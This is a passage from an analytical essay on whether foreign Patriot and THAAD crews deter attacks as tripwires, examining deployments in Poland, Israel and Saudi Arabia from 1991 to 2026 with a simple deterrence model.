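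Hegseth and Rutte may have made such probing safer. Schelling counted uncertainty about the response as part of the threat, and their statements removed much of that uncertainty within about a day of the first missile. The two men had understandable reasons, since several allies were alarmed at the thought of joining the war and Ankara wanted calm, but they could have said instead that they would decide when they knew more. Three more missiles followed, though there is no evidence that the statements encouraged them.

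An American crew could hardly have raised Iran's expectation of American attacks in March 2026, because the attacks were already under way. The German crew that replaced it could bring a new country into the war if a missile killed some of its 150 soldiers, which Tehran might well want to avoid. But Germany alone has little power to punish Iran, so in the model's terms the German crew may raise p quite a lot while C, the harm Iran would suffer from a purely German response, stays low.

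## American, German and Dutch batteries in Poland, 2010 to 2026

Poland has the same treaty guarantee as Turkey, but the rival it fears, Russia, has nuclear weapons. The first Patriot crews to serve in Poland were Americans who came to train Polish soldiers from 2010 and had no interceptors. Their deployment is the closest test of how much a crew signals commitment when it cannot shoot anything down.

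### Launchers without missiles at Morąg

In 2008 Poland agreed to host an American base for interceptors against long-range Iranian missiles, and it wanted a Patriot battery as part of the deal. The *Declaration on Strategic Cooperation* (2008) announced that an American battery would begin deploying to Poland in 2009 and that the two countries aimed to open a garrison for it by 2012. They signed it on August 20, days after Russia invaded Georgia. The declaration mentions joint training but not whether the battery would be armed.

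That autumn the Americans explained that the Patriots would not, at least at first, join Poland's air defense system. Stanisław Komorowski, the deputy defense minister, replied angrily that Poland expected operational missiles, not "potted plants." The American ambassador, Victor Ashe, recorded the remark in a February 2009 cable that WikiLeaks later released, according to the Kyiv Post's *WikiLeaks*. Ashe added that nobody had yet told the Poles that the battery would come without missiles, according to Watching America's *Faithful Ally* (2011). The Poles also expected about 110 Americans to stay permanently.

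Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009) reproduces the American record of a meeting in Warsaw in the autumn of 2009. Alexander Vershbow, an assistant secretary of defense, told Polish officials there that the American battery's rotations were solely for training and exercises and would not add to Poland's air defenses. A general in his delegation said the battery would not be operational at any time.

The battery arrived at Morąg, a town in northeastern Poland, in May 2010 without live missiles. It had six launchers, according to the Associated Press report *Poland welcomes arrival of US soldiers with Patriot missile battery*, carried by Fox News. The new American ambassador said missiles might follow, but an Army spokesman told Reuters that there were none at Morąg, "nor will we ever have" any, according to TradeArabia's *US Patriot missiles in Poland irk Russia* (2010). Two months later the same spokesman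 said that live missiles would eventually be used to teach handling and storage, but at another site and never in working order, according to Stars and Stripes' *US Army's presence in Poland most significant since World War II* (2010). Between 80 and 150 soldiers came for 30 days at a time, four times a year, leaving Morąg without a crew for two-thirds of the year.

#### What Warsaw and Moscow made of it

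Komorowski told the Americans that the battery would add little to Poland's air defense but mattered as a symbol. Polish officials had already said they wanted an American military footprint "to bolster Article 5 guarantees," according to a May 2009 cable published by RMF24, a Polish radio station. At the Warsaw meeting, Vershbow offered to replace the planned garrison with visiting F-16 fighters, transport aircraft or a naval special forces unit, and Komorowski preferred the F-16s. A government that wanted the Patriots mainly to stop missiles would hardly have welcomed transport planes instead. But Warsaw had first asked for working missiles, and it came to value the symbol more once it knew it would not get them.

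Moscow objected even though the launchers were empty. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, said he could not see why anyone would want to give the impression that Poland was bracing itself against Russia. His ministry asked for the battery to move farther from Kaliningrad, the Russian territory about 60 kilometers away, and one of his deputies said the deployment grossly violated Russia's 1997 agreement with NATO. The ministry also conceded that Patriots did not directly threaten Russia, and said it was not considering sending Iskander ballistic missiles to Kaliningrad in response. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Moscow Objects to Patriots in Poland* said Poles saw the soldiers as a tripwire force, and suggested that Moscow was objecting on principle, because something more dangerous might follow if it accepted a training battery. In December the Russian foreign ministry also complained about plans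 to station American aircraft in Poland, according to OSW's *American military cooperation* (2010).

Since these launchers could not fire, Moscow must have objected either to the Americans' presence or to what might follow them. Neither objection implies that it expected the United States to go to war over a hundred instructors. Russia was not about to attack Poland in 2010, so the Morąg deployment is evidence of how the two governments interpreted a crew, but not of whether the crew could have prevented an attack.

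### American crews at the Ukraine supply hub

Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States moved two armed Patriot batteries from Germany to southeastern Poland, where Rzeszów-Jasionka airport was becoming the main transfer point for Western weapons. Adamowski (2025) reported in *German Patriot batteries begin guarding Ukraine aid hub in Poland* that, by 2025, the Polish defense ministry estimated that 90 to 95 percent of Western military equipment for Ukraine went through the hub.

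According to Air Force Times' *Two Army Patriot missile batteries dispatched to Poland* (2022), an American spokesman said the batteries were a force protection measure that "underpins our commitment to Article Five" and would not support offensive operations. A day earlier, the United States had rejected a Polish plan to pass fighter jets to Ukraine. It was ready to put its own soldiers a few dozen miles from the war, provided they stayed on NATO's side of the border.

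One of the two batteries had only 60-some soldiers when Stars and Stripes (2023) visited it a year later. They had moved to Poland with less than a week's notice, set up in an open field, and lived in their vehicles. Their job was to keep the aid moving and protect the people nearby. Deployments normally last nine months at most, but NATO leaders did not want any gap in coverage, and a sergeant said his soldiers were exhausted. Stars and Stripes noted that most analysts credited Article 5 with keeping Russia from attacking. The Army kept replacing the crews until early 2025. These repeated deployments are better evidence of American commitment than the hurried arrival, because the Army took on the burden again each time.

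### Warsaw asks Berlin to send its Patriots to Ukraine

On November 15, 2022, a missile killed two men in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Polish and NATO officials concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian interceptor. Germany offered Poland Patriot batteries, and Mariusz Błaszczak, the Polish defense minister, welcomed the offer. Two days later, after another Russian bombardment of Ukraine, he asked Berlin to put the batteries in western Ukraine instead, where they could protect Ukrainians and the Polish border.

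Christine Lambrecht, the German defense minister, answered that the Patriots were part of NATO's integrated air defense and meant for NATO territory, and that using them elsewhere would first require talks with the allies. Jens Stoltenberg, NATO's secretary general, said that national governments decide about particular weapons, which left the choice to Germany.

Ukraine had no trained Patriot crews, so German soldiers would have had to operate the batteries if they were to be used immediately. Germans firing at Russian aircraft from Ukrainian soil would have been fighting in the war. Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, warned on November 29 that if NATO sent Patriots to Ukraine along with its own personnel, they would immediately become a legitimate target.

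Jarosław Kaczyński, the leader of Poland's ruling party, said that nothing in Germany's attitude so far suggested that its crews would decide to shoot at Russian missiles. The charge suited him politically, since he was campaigning against Berlin on several issues at the time, but the same concern applies to any host state. If the patron's soldiers decide whether to fire, the host is protected only against missiles the patron is willing to shoot down.

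Błaszczak gave way in early December. On January 5, 2023, within six weeks of Lambrecht's refusal, Germany promised Ukraine a Patriot battery. The United States had promised one two weeks earlier. Ukrainians would operate both, so Germany was still not sending soldiers. It may also have been waiting for the United States to go first.

Berlin was willing to put German crews in Poland because it thought Russia was unlikely to attack them there, as Reiter would expect of cautious leaders. A crew's arrival in Poland is therefore weaker evidence of what its government would do after an attack.

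### From American to European crews

The first German batteries went to Zamość, near the Ukrainian border, with about 350 soldiers (Fiorenza, 2023), and stayed until November 2023. In early 2025, a second German force relieved the Americans at the Rzeszów logistics hub (Fiorenza, *Germany deploys Patriot air-defence systems to Poland*). Dutch crews followed on December 1, 2025 (NL Times, *300 Dutch soldiers with Patriot air defense systems stationed in Poland*). Half of the Dutch soldiers went home in June 2026, but the Patriots stayed (Erkul Dayanc, *Dutch Patriot systems to remain in Poland to protect NATO logistics hub*, 2026). Swedish troops were due to replace the rest in December 2026 (Großwald, *Sweden Sends a Patriot Unit to NATO's Rzeszów Logistics Hub From December*, 2026).

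| Period | Patriot crews | Soldiers | What they protected | Source for the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | American, in rotation | 80–150 | Nothing; training only | Stars and Stripes |
| March 2022 to early 2025 | American, two batteries at first | 60-some in one battery | Rzeszów hub | Stars and Stripes |
| January to November 2023 | German, three units | About 350 | Zamość area | Fiorenza |
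| January to December 2025 | German, two systems | About 200 | Rzeszów hub | Fiorenza |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | Dutch, two systems, with shorter-range and counter-drone weapons | 300 | Rzeszów hub | NL Times |
| June to December 2026 | Dutch, Patriots only | About 150 | Rzeszów hub | Erkul Dayanc |
| From December 2026 (planned) | Swedish | About 100 | Rzeszów hub | Großwald |

The interceptors changed little when the Germans took over, but an attack on the hub became less likely to kill Americans. At first the United States kept some short-range air defenses there. In April 2025 it announced that it would move its soldiers and equipment from Jasionka to other parts of Poland, which it said would save tens of millions of dollars a year, according to Notes from Poland's *US to withdraw military from Ukraine aid hub in Poland* (2025). Some Poles feared that this began an American departure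 from Eastern Europe, as Lepiarz (2025) reported in *Concern in Poland about US decision to reposition troops*. The American troops elsewhere in Poland still gave the United States a stake in the country's defense, but an American president would have been freer to treat a precise strike on the airport as a European matter.

European governments also have fewer batteries to spare. Boris Pistorius, who had succeeded Lambrecht, said on arrival that the German systems could probably not stay beyond six months because Germany would need them at home, but they stayed for more than ten. The Netherlands sent two of its three Patriot systems, according to the Polish defense minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, in Notes from Poland's *Netherlands to station 300 soldiers and two Patriot missiles in Poland* (2025). The Dutch gave up far more of their defenses at home to send this signal than the United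 States did by sending two batteries from its much larger force, even though the Dutch could do Russia much less harm in a war.

Each European crew's deployment has an end date, and Sweden's government needed parliament's consent for the part of its mission that falls in 2027. But NATO had approved the plan for the following year before the public knew which country would carry it out. By taking turns, the allies avoid the main weakness of a deployment that one patron funds month by month. Russia can expect a battery at Rzeszów next year, but it will not know long in advance which country's soldiers an attack would kill.

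Poland's own Patriot force became fully operational in December 2025, but Poland still wanted foreign crews at the hub. Kosiniak-Kamysz stressed in September 2026 that the Patriots there would be allied, not Polish, according to Do Rzeczy's *Co dalej z Patriotami w Jasionce?*. Poland was sending its own launchers to the Lublin region and to a refinery at Płock, so the allied batteries also meant it did not have to spread them over another site.

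### The drones of September 2025

On the night of September 9–10, 2025, during a large attack on Ukraine, Russian drones flew into Poland, some of them from Belarus. Polish officials first counted 19 violations of their airspace and later 21 drones. Many were decoys made of cheap foam and plywood. German newspapers reported that several of the drones had been heading for the Rzeszów hub.

Dutch F-35s and Polish F-16s shot down three or four of the drones, the first time NATO aircraft had fired on such intruders over allied territory. An Italian surveillance plane and a NATO tanker supported them. The German Patriot crews at Rzeszów went on alert and tracked drones on their radars but did not fire. Interceptors that cost millions of dollars each are poorly suited to shooting down decoys, and fighters can fly to wherever the intruder is. In Egypt, too, Soviet pilots confronted Israeli aircraft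 while most Soviet missile crews waited near the places they guarded.

Russia said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland, and Belarus said jamming had thrown drones off course. Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, called the incursion deliberate, but President Trump said it could have been a mistake. Poland asked for consultations under Article 4, and on September 12 NATO announced Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen air defenses along its eastern border. Denmark, France and Germany contributed fighters, and Denmark also offered an air defense frigate. None of the allies retaliated against Russia.

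Russia may have learned from this that allied pilots would shoot. That partly answers Kaczyński's doubt of 2022, though the pilots were Dutch rather than German and the targets were drones rather than missiles. Russia could also see that the allies would limit their response to Polish airspace.

### Three cruise missiles in November 2026

On the night of November 19–20, 2026, three Russian Kh-101 cruise missiles came down in southeastern Poland, according to Defence24's *A Russian drone over Poland*. The one closest to the hub fell near Rudnik nad Sanem, about 40 kilometers from the airport. Nobody was hurt. NATO sent up Polish, Swedish and Dutch aircraft, but neither the aircraft nor any ground crew fired. According to Antena 3's *ISW*, General Ireneusz Nowak, the Polish operational commander, said the situation had not met the conditions in Poland's rules of engagement. In July the government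 had said its forces would intercept missiles that could threaten inhabited areas.

The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged the incursion deliberate. Between 5,000 and 6,000 soldiers from Britain, France and other countries that might send troops to Ukraine after the war were holding an exercise at Nowa Dęba, about 35 kilometers from where one missile fell. Several defense ministers were there or on their way. Tusk and Rutte said the timing was no coincidence. Trump said Putin had been landing drones and "a couple of little missiles" in Poland "by mistake," according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian unmanned aerial vehicle violates Polish airspace days after missile incursion*.

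If the incursion was deliberate, the presence of thousands of soldiers from two nuclear powers did not deter Russia from sending missiles close to them, though Russia avoided hitting them. A rival can probe a tripwire force this way to judge how close it can come. If the missiles went astray, as some have before, we can learn nothing from the episode about how Moscow regards foreign troops.

The allies again responded with more defense. NATO sent a surveillance aircraft, Poland asked for F-35s, and Rutte promised in Warsaw that the alliance would defend the whole country, according to *O nouă incursiune rusească în spațiul aerian al NATO* (Ion 2026). On November 23 another Russian drone crossed the border. This time the Polish commander authorized his forces to shoot it down, but they held their fire when it turned east because the wreckage might have hurt people on the ground.

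### Why Russia has not struck the hub

Russia has never openly attacked Rzeszów, although the hub is within easy reach and most of the Western weapons used against Russian soldiers pass through it. In March 2022, four days after the Pentagon announced the two batteries, Russian missiles killed dozens of people at Yavoriv, a Ukrainian military base about 25 kilometers from the Polish border. Range therefore cannot explain why Russia has not openly attacked Rzeszów. Yavoriv had no battery crewed by a protecting power and Ukraine had no defense treaty, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether the batteries or the treaty protected Rzeszów.

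Russia's priorities probably explain only part of its restraint. Moscow may find it simpler to hit weapons after they enter Ukraine, but it hasn't ignored the supply routes in Poland. Polish authorities broke up a spy ring in 2023 that had put cameras along railways leading to the hub, and they blamed Russian intelligence for an explosion on the Warsaw–Lublin line in November 2025. Slack expects tripwires to divert a rival toward methods like these. A missile crew can't protect a railway track from a planted bomb, and the bomb is unlikely to kill the crew.

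The interceptors make a strike on the airport less attractive, since Russia would have to use more missiles and might still fail. They are unlikely to deter a strike by themselves, because Russia often sends dozens of missiles and hundreds of drones at Ukraine in one night, enough to overwhelm two batteries. They also can't be the reason Russia spares Polish railways, depots and factories that no Patriot covers. Russia did not attack Zamość when the Germans left in 2023.

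The alliance explains all of these places. In the earlier model, the rival stood to gain 100 from a strike and lose 300 if the patron retaliated. Russia could lose far more in a war with NATO, so suppose the loss is 3,000. A chance of retaliation just above 3 percent is then enough to deter the strike, even with no interceptors. If Moscow already puts the chance at 10 percent because of Article 5, raising it to 20 percent with a crew does not change its decision. The crew matters only if Moscow has serious doubts about the treaty. If it thought the chance was 2 percent and the crew raised it to 5, the expected loss would rise from 60 to 150, which is more than the strike would gain.

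Those doubts may have grown since 2025, which would make the crews more important just as the Americans handed over the job. Both of the large incursions came after American crews had left the hub. But by then Russia was also launching many more drones, and Washington's attitude to the whole alliance had changed, so the handover may have had no effect. A few months without any foreign crew at the hub would be the clearest test, but NATO has deliberately avoided such a gap.

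Flight data from the recovered drones could help if investigators can establish whether Moscow programmed any of them to reach Rzeszów or to turn away before it. Records of what Russian planners asked about the crews would be more useful. If the planners asked how many interceptors there were but not which country's soldiers operated them, the crews probably added little to deterrence.

The most direct Russian statement so far is Medvedev's 2022 threat to attack NATO's Patriot crews if they went to Ukraine. Russia left similar crews with the same interceptors alone in Poland. Medvedev often makes threats that Russia does not carry out, and this one was meant to keep the batteries out of Ukraine. But Germany made the same distinction between Poland and Ukraine when it sent its soldiers to Zamość and refused to send them into Ukraine.

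## American crews in Israel, 1991 and since 2024

Unlike the German crews in Poland, American crews have gone to Israel when attacks were already under way or likely to resume. Iraq was firing missiles at Israeli cities when American Patriots arrived in January 1991, and Iran had just fired its second large salvo of the year when a THAAD battery arrived in October 2024. Israel, unlike Poland, has no defense treaty with the United States, so Iraq and Iran could potentially learn more from the presence of an American crew than Russia could from a crew in Poland. But in both cases Washington was at least as concerned with what Israel would do next as with what Iraq or Iran would do.

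### Keeping Israel out of the Gulf War

Israel at first declined an American offer of Patriots and soldiers to operate them, days before the first Iraqi missiles landed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel Reportedly Declined U.S. Offer of Patriot Missiles* (1991), a Reuters report. Israeli leaders had long insisted on defending the country themselves. Israel already owned some Patriots, but its crews had not finished training, and the systems could shoot down only aircraft until an upgrade planned for April.

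Iraq fired about ten Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel on January 18 and 19, 1991, and Israel then asked for American crews. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rushes Defenses to Israel* (1991) reported that two batteries and about 30 soldiers, the first American combat troops assigned to duty in Israel, arrived on January 19 and were ready almost immediately. By the time the force left in April, it had four batteries and nearly 700 soldiers, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

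The United States sent the crews largely to keep Israel from retaliating against Iraq. Saddam Hussein wanted to draw Israel into the war because the Arab governments in the American coalition might not be willing to fight on Israel's side. On the day the crews arrived, senior Israeli sources said their government was moving toward a major strike on Iraq. A Pentagon official said that the more missiles the United States stopped, the easier it would be for Israel to hold back, "but it's not a quid pro quo." American officials said they had neither sought nor received a promise of restraint.

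Israel never retaliated, although Iraq attacked it with Scuds 39 times, according to *Israel and the Conflict*, a chapter on an Oxford University website. On January 22 a Scud got past the Patriots and hit the Tel Aviv area. Seventy people were injured, three elderly people died of heart attacks, and pressure to retaliate grew, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. Israel still held back, but it is hard to say how much of this restraint the crews produced. By then President Bush was telephoning Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir, American aircraft were hunting for the launchers in western Iraq, and most Israelis supported restraint. The United States also withheld the identification codes that Israeli pilots would have needed to fly safely among American aircraft.

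Moshe Arens, Israel's defense minister at the time, later argued that Washington had exaggerated the danger to the coalition. In Mosaic's *Israel Agreed Not to Retaliate During the Persian Gulf War* (2018), he recounts that King Fahd of Saudi Arabia told the American secretary of state in November 1990 that Saudi forces would keep fighting on the American side if Israel defended itself. If Arens is right, Israel's restraint helped the coalition less than Israel believed, but the American crews may still have helped persuade Israel to hold back.

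The American crews in Israel did not deter Iraq in 1991, and it's hard to see how they could have. Iraq kept firing for five weeks. The United States was already bombing Iraq heavily, so the crews could not make American attacks much more likely, and Saddam would have welcomed Israeli retaliation.

### The dispute over Patriot's performance

In February 1991 President Bush told workers at a Patriot factory that the system had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged. The official figures fell steadily after that. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, concluded in its April 1992 testimony, *Operation Desert Storm*, that the Army's documents did not support its project manager's claim of success against 70 percent of the Scuds. By then the Army claimed success in more than 40 percent of engagements in Israel and more than 70 percent in Saudi Arabia. The Los Angeles Times (1992) pointed out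 that the Army used the word "successful" loosely. By the Army's count, Patriots had hit about 35 Scuds but destroyed only about two dozen warheads.

In September GAO reported strong evidence of a kill, such as a disabled Scud with Patriot fragments in it, in only about 9 percent of cases. Another 16 percent had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. The Army had not collected the data needed to calculate the true success rate, so some of the remaining cases may have been kills that nobody could prove.

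Postol (1992), a physicist at MIT, thought the true rate was close to zero. Iraq had lengthened the Scud's fuel tanks to increase its range, and the modified missiles tended to break up as they fell, which presented the Patriot with several possible targets. Postol studied television footage of roughly 30 percent of the engagements. He told Congress that in one of them the Patriot seemed to have homed in on a piece of fuel tank, while the warhead exploded on the ground about 11 seconds later. According to GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), he concluded that Patriots had destroyed no warheads and had not reduced damage in the areas they defended. Patriot's defenders objected that ordinary television cameras record too few frames per second to show where two such fast objects met.

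Even by the Army's figures, most engagements over Israel failed. But the Israeli cabinet had to decide in January and February 1991, when viewers around the world saw fireballs that looked like hits. Some Israelis had doubts within days, and after the January 22 attack one suggested that the Patriot had "just knocked the Scud around a bit." The crews could still reassure Israelis, because they showed that the United States was taking the attacks seriously and sharing some of the danger. This reassurance might not have lasted if a Scud had killed fifty people in an apartment building.

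### The THAAD battery of October 2024

Iran attacked Israel directly on April 13 and October 1, 2024. On October 13, as Israel prepared to strike back, the Pentagon announced that it would send a THAAD battery and its crew. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Maj. Gen. Pat Ryder* (2024) described the decision as a sign of an "ironclad commitment" to defend Israel and the Americans there. The first soldiers landed on October 14, and the battery was in place by October 22, with about 100 soldiers.

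Israel's Arrow 2 system could already shoot down ballistic missiles and does roughly the same job as THAAD, so the American battery mainly added interceptors, Sidharth Kaushal, a British defense analyst, told Brennan (2024) in *Why America's THAAD defense deployment to Israel is a 'gamble'*. The extra capacity was valuable after a year of fighting. But the United States had only seven THAAD batteries, and the Army secretary, Christine Wormuth, admitted that her air defense units were the most stretched in the Army. She called the deployment a "visible statement of our commitment to the security of Israel."

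Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that the United States was risking its troops' lives by sending them to operate missile systems in Israel, and that Iran had "no red lines" in defending itself, according to ABC News' *Middle East latest*. Reuters took him to mean that Iran would respond to an Israeli strike instead of absorbing it as it had in the spring (The Financial Express' *Iran has no red line in defending itself, foreign minister says*). The defense minister, Aziz Nasirzadeh, dismissed the delivery of the THAAD battery as psychological warfare, according to Telangana Today's *Iran terms US’ THAAD delivery to Israel ‘psychological warfare’* (2024). Hossein Salami, the head of the Revolutionary Guards, told Israelis not to trust the battery, according to Al Arabiya's *Iran’s IRGC chief warns will hit Israel ‘painfully’ if attacks Iranian targets* (2024).

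None of the three men acknowledged that killing the crew might bring the United States into the war, though they would be unlikely to say so in public even if they believed it. Araghchi tried to reverse the tripwire's effect by presenting the danger to the soldiers as a reason for Americans to stay away. He had some reason to expect Americans to listen. In a Chicago Council poll that summer, only about four in ten supported sending troops to defend Israel if its neighbors attacked it. Support had been around 55 percent until 2021.

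American analysts disagreed about whether the deployment was wise. Raphael Cohen of the RAND Corporation said it showed that Washington "will fight if necessary," in Al-Monitor's *US missile battery deployment deepens role in Israel-Iran conflict* (2024). Daniel Davis of Defense Priorities, a group that favors a more restrained foreign policy, warned in Responsible Statecraft's *Biden sends US troops to Israel weeks ahead of election* that if Americans died, hawks would demand that the president fire back at Iran. He and Cohen largely agree about what the crew's deaths might do, since the pressure Davis fears is also supposed to deter Iran. The deterrent would be weaker if a president were sure to resist that pressure. Tom Karako, a missile defense specialist in Washington, worried more about the equipment. He called the battery, with its billion-dollar radar, "potentially a very expensive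 target."

Israel struck Iran on October 26, and Iran did not fire ballistic missiles at Israel again until the following June. The battery may have contributed to that pause, but so may the strike itself. Israel had not hit Iran's nuclear and oil sites, which made it easier for Tehran not to retaliate. It had also damaged Iranian air defenses and missile plants, leaving Iran more exposed if the fighting continued.

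### The war of June 2025

On June 13, 2025, Israel began a large air campaign against Iran's nuclear program, missile forces and commanders. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, said that night that the United States was not involved in the strikes, and warned Iran not to target American personnel. Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel over the next twelve days. The United States fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 ship-based SM-3s in response, according to news reports collected in CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*. JINSA's *US Used About a Quarter of its High-End Missile Interceptors*, a repost of a CNN report, gives a range of 100 to 150 THAADs and says that two batteries were in Israel. Each battery's launchers hold 48 interceptors, so the crews would have had to reload to fire 150.

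Arms Control Wonk's *Exhaustion and Inflection* reports an independent count of only 39 THAAD launches in videos, but the footage missed many of the Iranian strikes.

The crews did not deter these salvos. Iran was under attack and had much more at stake than a state deciding whether to start a war. It also seems to have accepted some risk of killing the Americans, since it could not know where every missile or piece of debris would fall.

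For nine days, American soldiers shot down Iranian missiles while the United States took no part in bombing Iran. On June 22, American aircraft and a submarine struck three Iranian nuclear sites. Iran replied with a missile attack on an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed within two days.

Nothing the administration said in public suggests that danger to the crews influenced the decision to strike. Trump said the aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. Israel lacked bombs heavy enough to reach Fordow, the most deeply buried enrichment plant, and the United States had them. The choice of targets also suggests that the crews were not the main concern, since a president who mainly wanted to protect them would have bombed the launchers that were firing at them. No American is known to have died at the batteries, so the tripwire was never properly tested. The crews may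 have mattered indirectly, because they were using up interceptors very quickly, which gave Washington a reason to want a short war. But Washington could have pursued a short war by pressing Israel to stop as well as by joining in.

In June 2025, American crews helped defend Israel for nine days before the United States bombed Iran. This suggests that a patron can defend its host for some time without committing itself to punish the rival. A rival could easily misread the episode as a tripwire working, because the bombing came after the crews had deployed and come under missile fire.

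### Half the stockpile in 2026

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran together in February 2026, Tehran could learn little about whether Washington would fight from the presence of American crews in Israel or Turkey. The crews in Israel still had many missiles to intercept. The United States fired more than 200 THAAD interceptors to defend Israel, about half its stock, and more than 100 missiles from ships. Israel fired fewer than 100 of its Arrows and about 90 of its shorter-range David's Sling interceptors. These figures come from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. bears brunt of Israel’s missile defense, Pentagon assessments show* (2026), a Washington Post report based on American officials. Payne Institute's *US Burned Through Up to 80% of THAAD Missiles in Iran War* (2026) estimates that the United States used up to 80% of its THAAD interceptors.

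The two governments had agreed in advance on a plan that in effect left most of the ballistic missiles to THAAD and the American ships, so Israel did not have to plead for help after the missiles were launched. Israel saved its best interceptors and used its cheaper systems against Hezbollah and the Houthis. The Pentagon said that both countries had shared the burden equitably.

The deployment seems to have grown again that autumn, as Washington prepared for possible new strikes. In late October the Army was moving a Patriot system from Texas to the Middle East. The headline of The Jerusalem Post's *US deploys Patriot system in Israel amid preparations for Iran strikes* gives Israel as the destination, but the article gives only the region. In November, amateur flight trackers followed American transport aircraft from Texas to an Israeli air base, which suggested that a full Patriot battery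 was on its way, according to Mesazhi's *SHBA-ja mund të dislokojë një tjetër sistem Patriot në Izrael*. Militarnyi's *Second U.S. THAAD Battery Spotted in Northern Israel* (2026) reports that on November 29 an independent researcher published satellite images that appear to show a second THAAD battery near Afula, in northern Israel. The battery may not be new to the country, since two had reportedly fought there in 2025. Neither deployment had official confirmation.

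Israeli Iron Dome, David's Sling and Arrow launchers seem to share the Afula site with American troops. If so, Iran could hardly attack the launchers without endangering Americans, which would strengthen a tripwire in peacetime. The tripwire had little value in 2026, when Iran was attacking American forces on purpose and had reportedly destroyed a half-billion-dollar American radar in Jordan in the first days of the war (International Business Times' *Iran Hit US Radars First, Then Hangars and Troop Housing*).

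### Did the crews embolden Israel?

In 1970 Egypt stepped up its attacks in Sinai once Soviet missiles protected its cities. Critics of the THAAD deployment feared that American protection would likewise encourage Israel to attack Iran, because every Iranian missile that an American crew shot down reduced the damage Israel would suffer in return.

The argument depends on how much Israel wanted to attack in the first place. Let B be what a host state expects to gain by striking its rival, L the damage that the rival's missiles would do in reply if nothing stopped them, and h the share of that damage that defenses prevent. The host strikes if

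B > (1 − h)L.

Suppose that L, the damage Israel would suffer without any defenses, is 100. Israel's own defenses prevent 60 percent of it, and an American battery raises this to 80 percent, so the expected damage falls from 40 to 20. The battery changes Israel's decision only if B, its expected gain from striking, lies between 20 and 40. If B is 60, Israel strikes with or without the battery.

There is good evidence that the Americans reduced the damage Israel had to expect. Washington announced the battery in October 2024 while Israel was choosing its targets, and Israel struck four days after the battery was in place. In June 2025 Israel started a war that was bound to bring hundreds of missiles, and American crews and ships fired well over 200 interceptors to defend it. The plan for 2026 is even stronger evidence, because Israel knew before the war that the Americans would be responsible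 for intercepting most of the ballistic missiles. One American official told the Post that Israel "is not capable of fighting and winning wars on its own."

But Israel had also shown that it would strike without American crews. It bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and it hit Iran in April 2024, when no American battery was in Israel. In October 2024 it was already planning its attack when the Pentagon announced the deployment. By June 2025 it had other reasons for confidence. Hezbollah was much weaker, and Iran's air defenses were so poor that Israel claimed full control of the air within days and said it had destroyed 120 missile launchers, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025).

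Israel would therefore probably have struck in October 2024 anyway, and quite possibly in June 2025. The American interceptors more likely affected how long it could keep fighting. Defenses that stop 80 percent of the damage on the first day will stop much less once the launchers are empty, and a government that expects to run out of interceptors in a week has to plan a shorter war. The 2026 war is a poor test of whether American protection emboldens Israel, because the United States was itself attacking Iran. American officials said that Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, had been central to persuading Trump to go to war, so Israel had helped to embolden the United States.

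The crews could restrain Israel in 1991 because Israel wanted to strike Iraq largely to stop the Scuds. The defenses seemed to stop the missiles, so Israel had less to gain from attacking, and B fell. In 2025 Israel wanted to destroy a nuclear program and a missile force, which interceptors could not do. Such crews can therefore restrain a host that wants to fight because missiles are hitting it, but encourage a host that has other reasons to fight and fears the missiles that would follow.

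Cohen thought the battery might also give Washington some leverage over Israel's plans. Reaction's *THAAD* went further, suggesting without citing a source that President Biden had sent it in return for a promise to spare Iran's nuclear sites. Israel did spare them that October. The day before the battery was announced, however, American officials had said Israel was narrowing its targets, according to Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, October 13, 2024* (2024), though the two governments could already have been discussing the battery by then. Eight months later, under a different American president, Israel bombed nuclear sites with the battery still in place. A patron can use a crew as leverage only if it is willing to withdraw it, which would be very hard while missiles were falling on the host's cities and on the patron's own citizens living there.

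## American and Israeli crews in the Gulf, 2019 to 2026

A patron can withdraw a crew much more easily in quiet times. The United States did so in spring 2020, when it took home batteries it had sent to Saudi Arabia to guard oil plants after an attack it blamed on Iran. American crews elsewhere in the region later came under fire from Iran and from the Houthis, the Iranian-aligned movement that controls much of western Yemen. Neither the Gulf monarchies nor Israel has a treaty with the United States as strong as NATO's Article 5.

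### Saudi oil after the Abqaiq attack

In September 2019 drones and missiles hit the Abqaiq processing plant and the Khurais oilfield, briefly knocking out 5.7 million barrels a day, about half of Saudi output. The National's *Saudi defences destroy drones in Ras Tanura as footage shows smoke* (2026) reports that the Houthis claimed the attack, but Washington and Riyadh blamed Iran, which denied it. American troops had begun moving into Prince Sultan Air Base that summer, but the base is roughly 300 kilometers from Abqaiq, so the attackers could hit the oil facilities without going near the troops.

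President Trump decided against striking Iran and sent air defenses to Saudi Arabia instead. The first group was one Patriot battery, four radars and about 200 troops, with two more Patriot batteries and a THAAD system on standby, according to AP's *US deploys air defense systems, troops to Saudi Arabia*. Most of the kingdom's own batteries were in the south, facing the Houthis, so the Americans concentrated on the north. A Pentagon spokesman quoted in Golos Islama's *Пентагон отправит радары и ракеты для укрепления обороны Саудовской Аравии* said the deployment would strengthen the defense of critical military and civilian infrastructure. The units on standby followed in October, and that autumn's reinforcements totaled about 3,000 troops.

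Trump said that Saudi Arabia had agreed to pay for the help. If it did, the signal was weaker, because a patron that is reimbursed gives up only the use of those units elsewhere. Iran could also see that the United States had sent the crews instead of retaliating. This suggested that the United States would respond to the next attack by sending more defenses.

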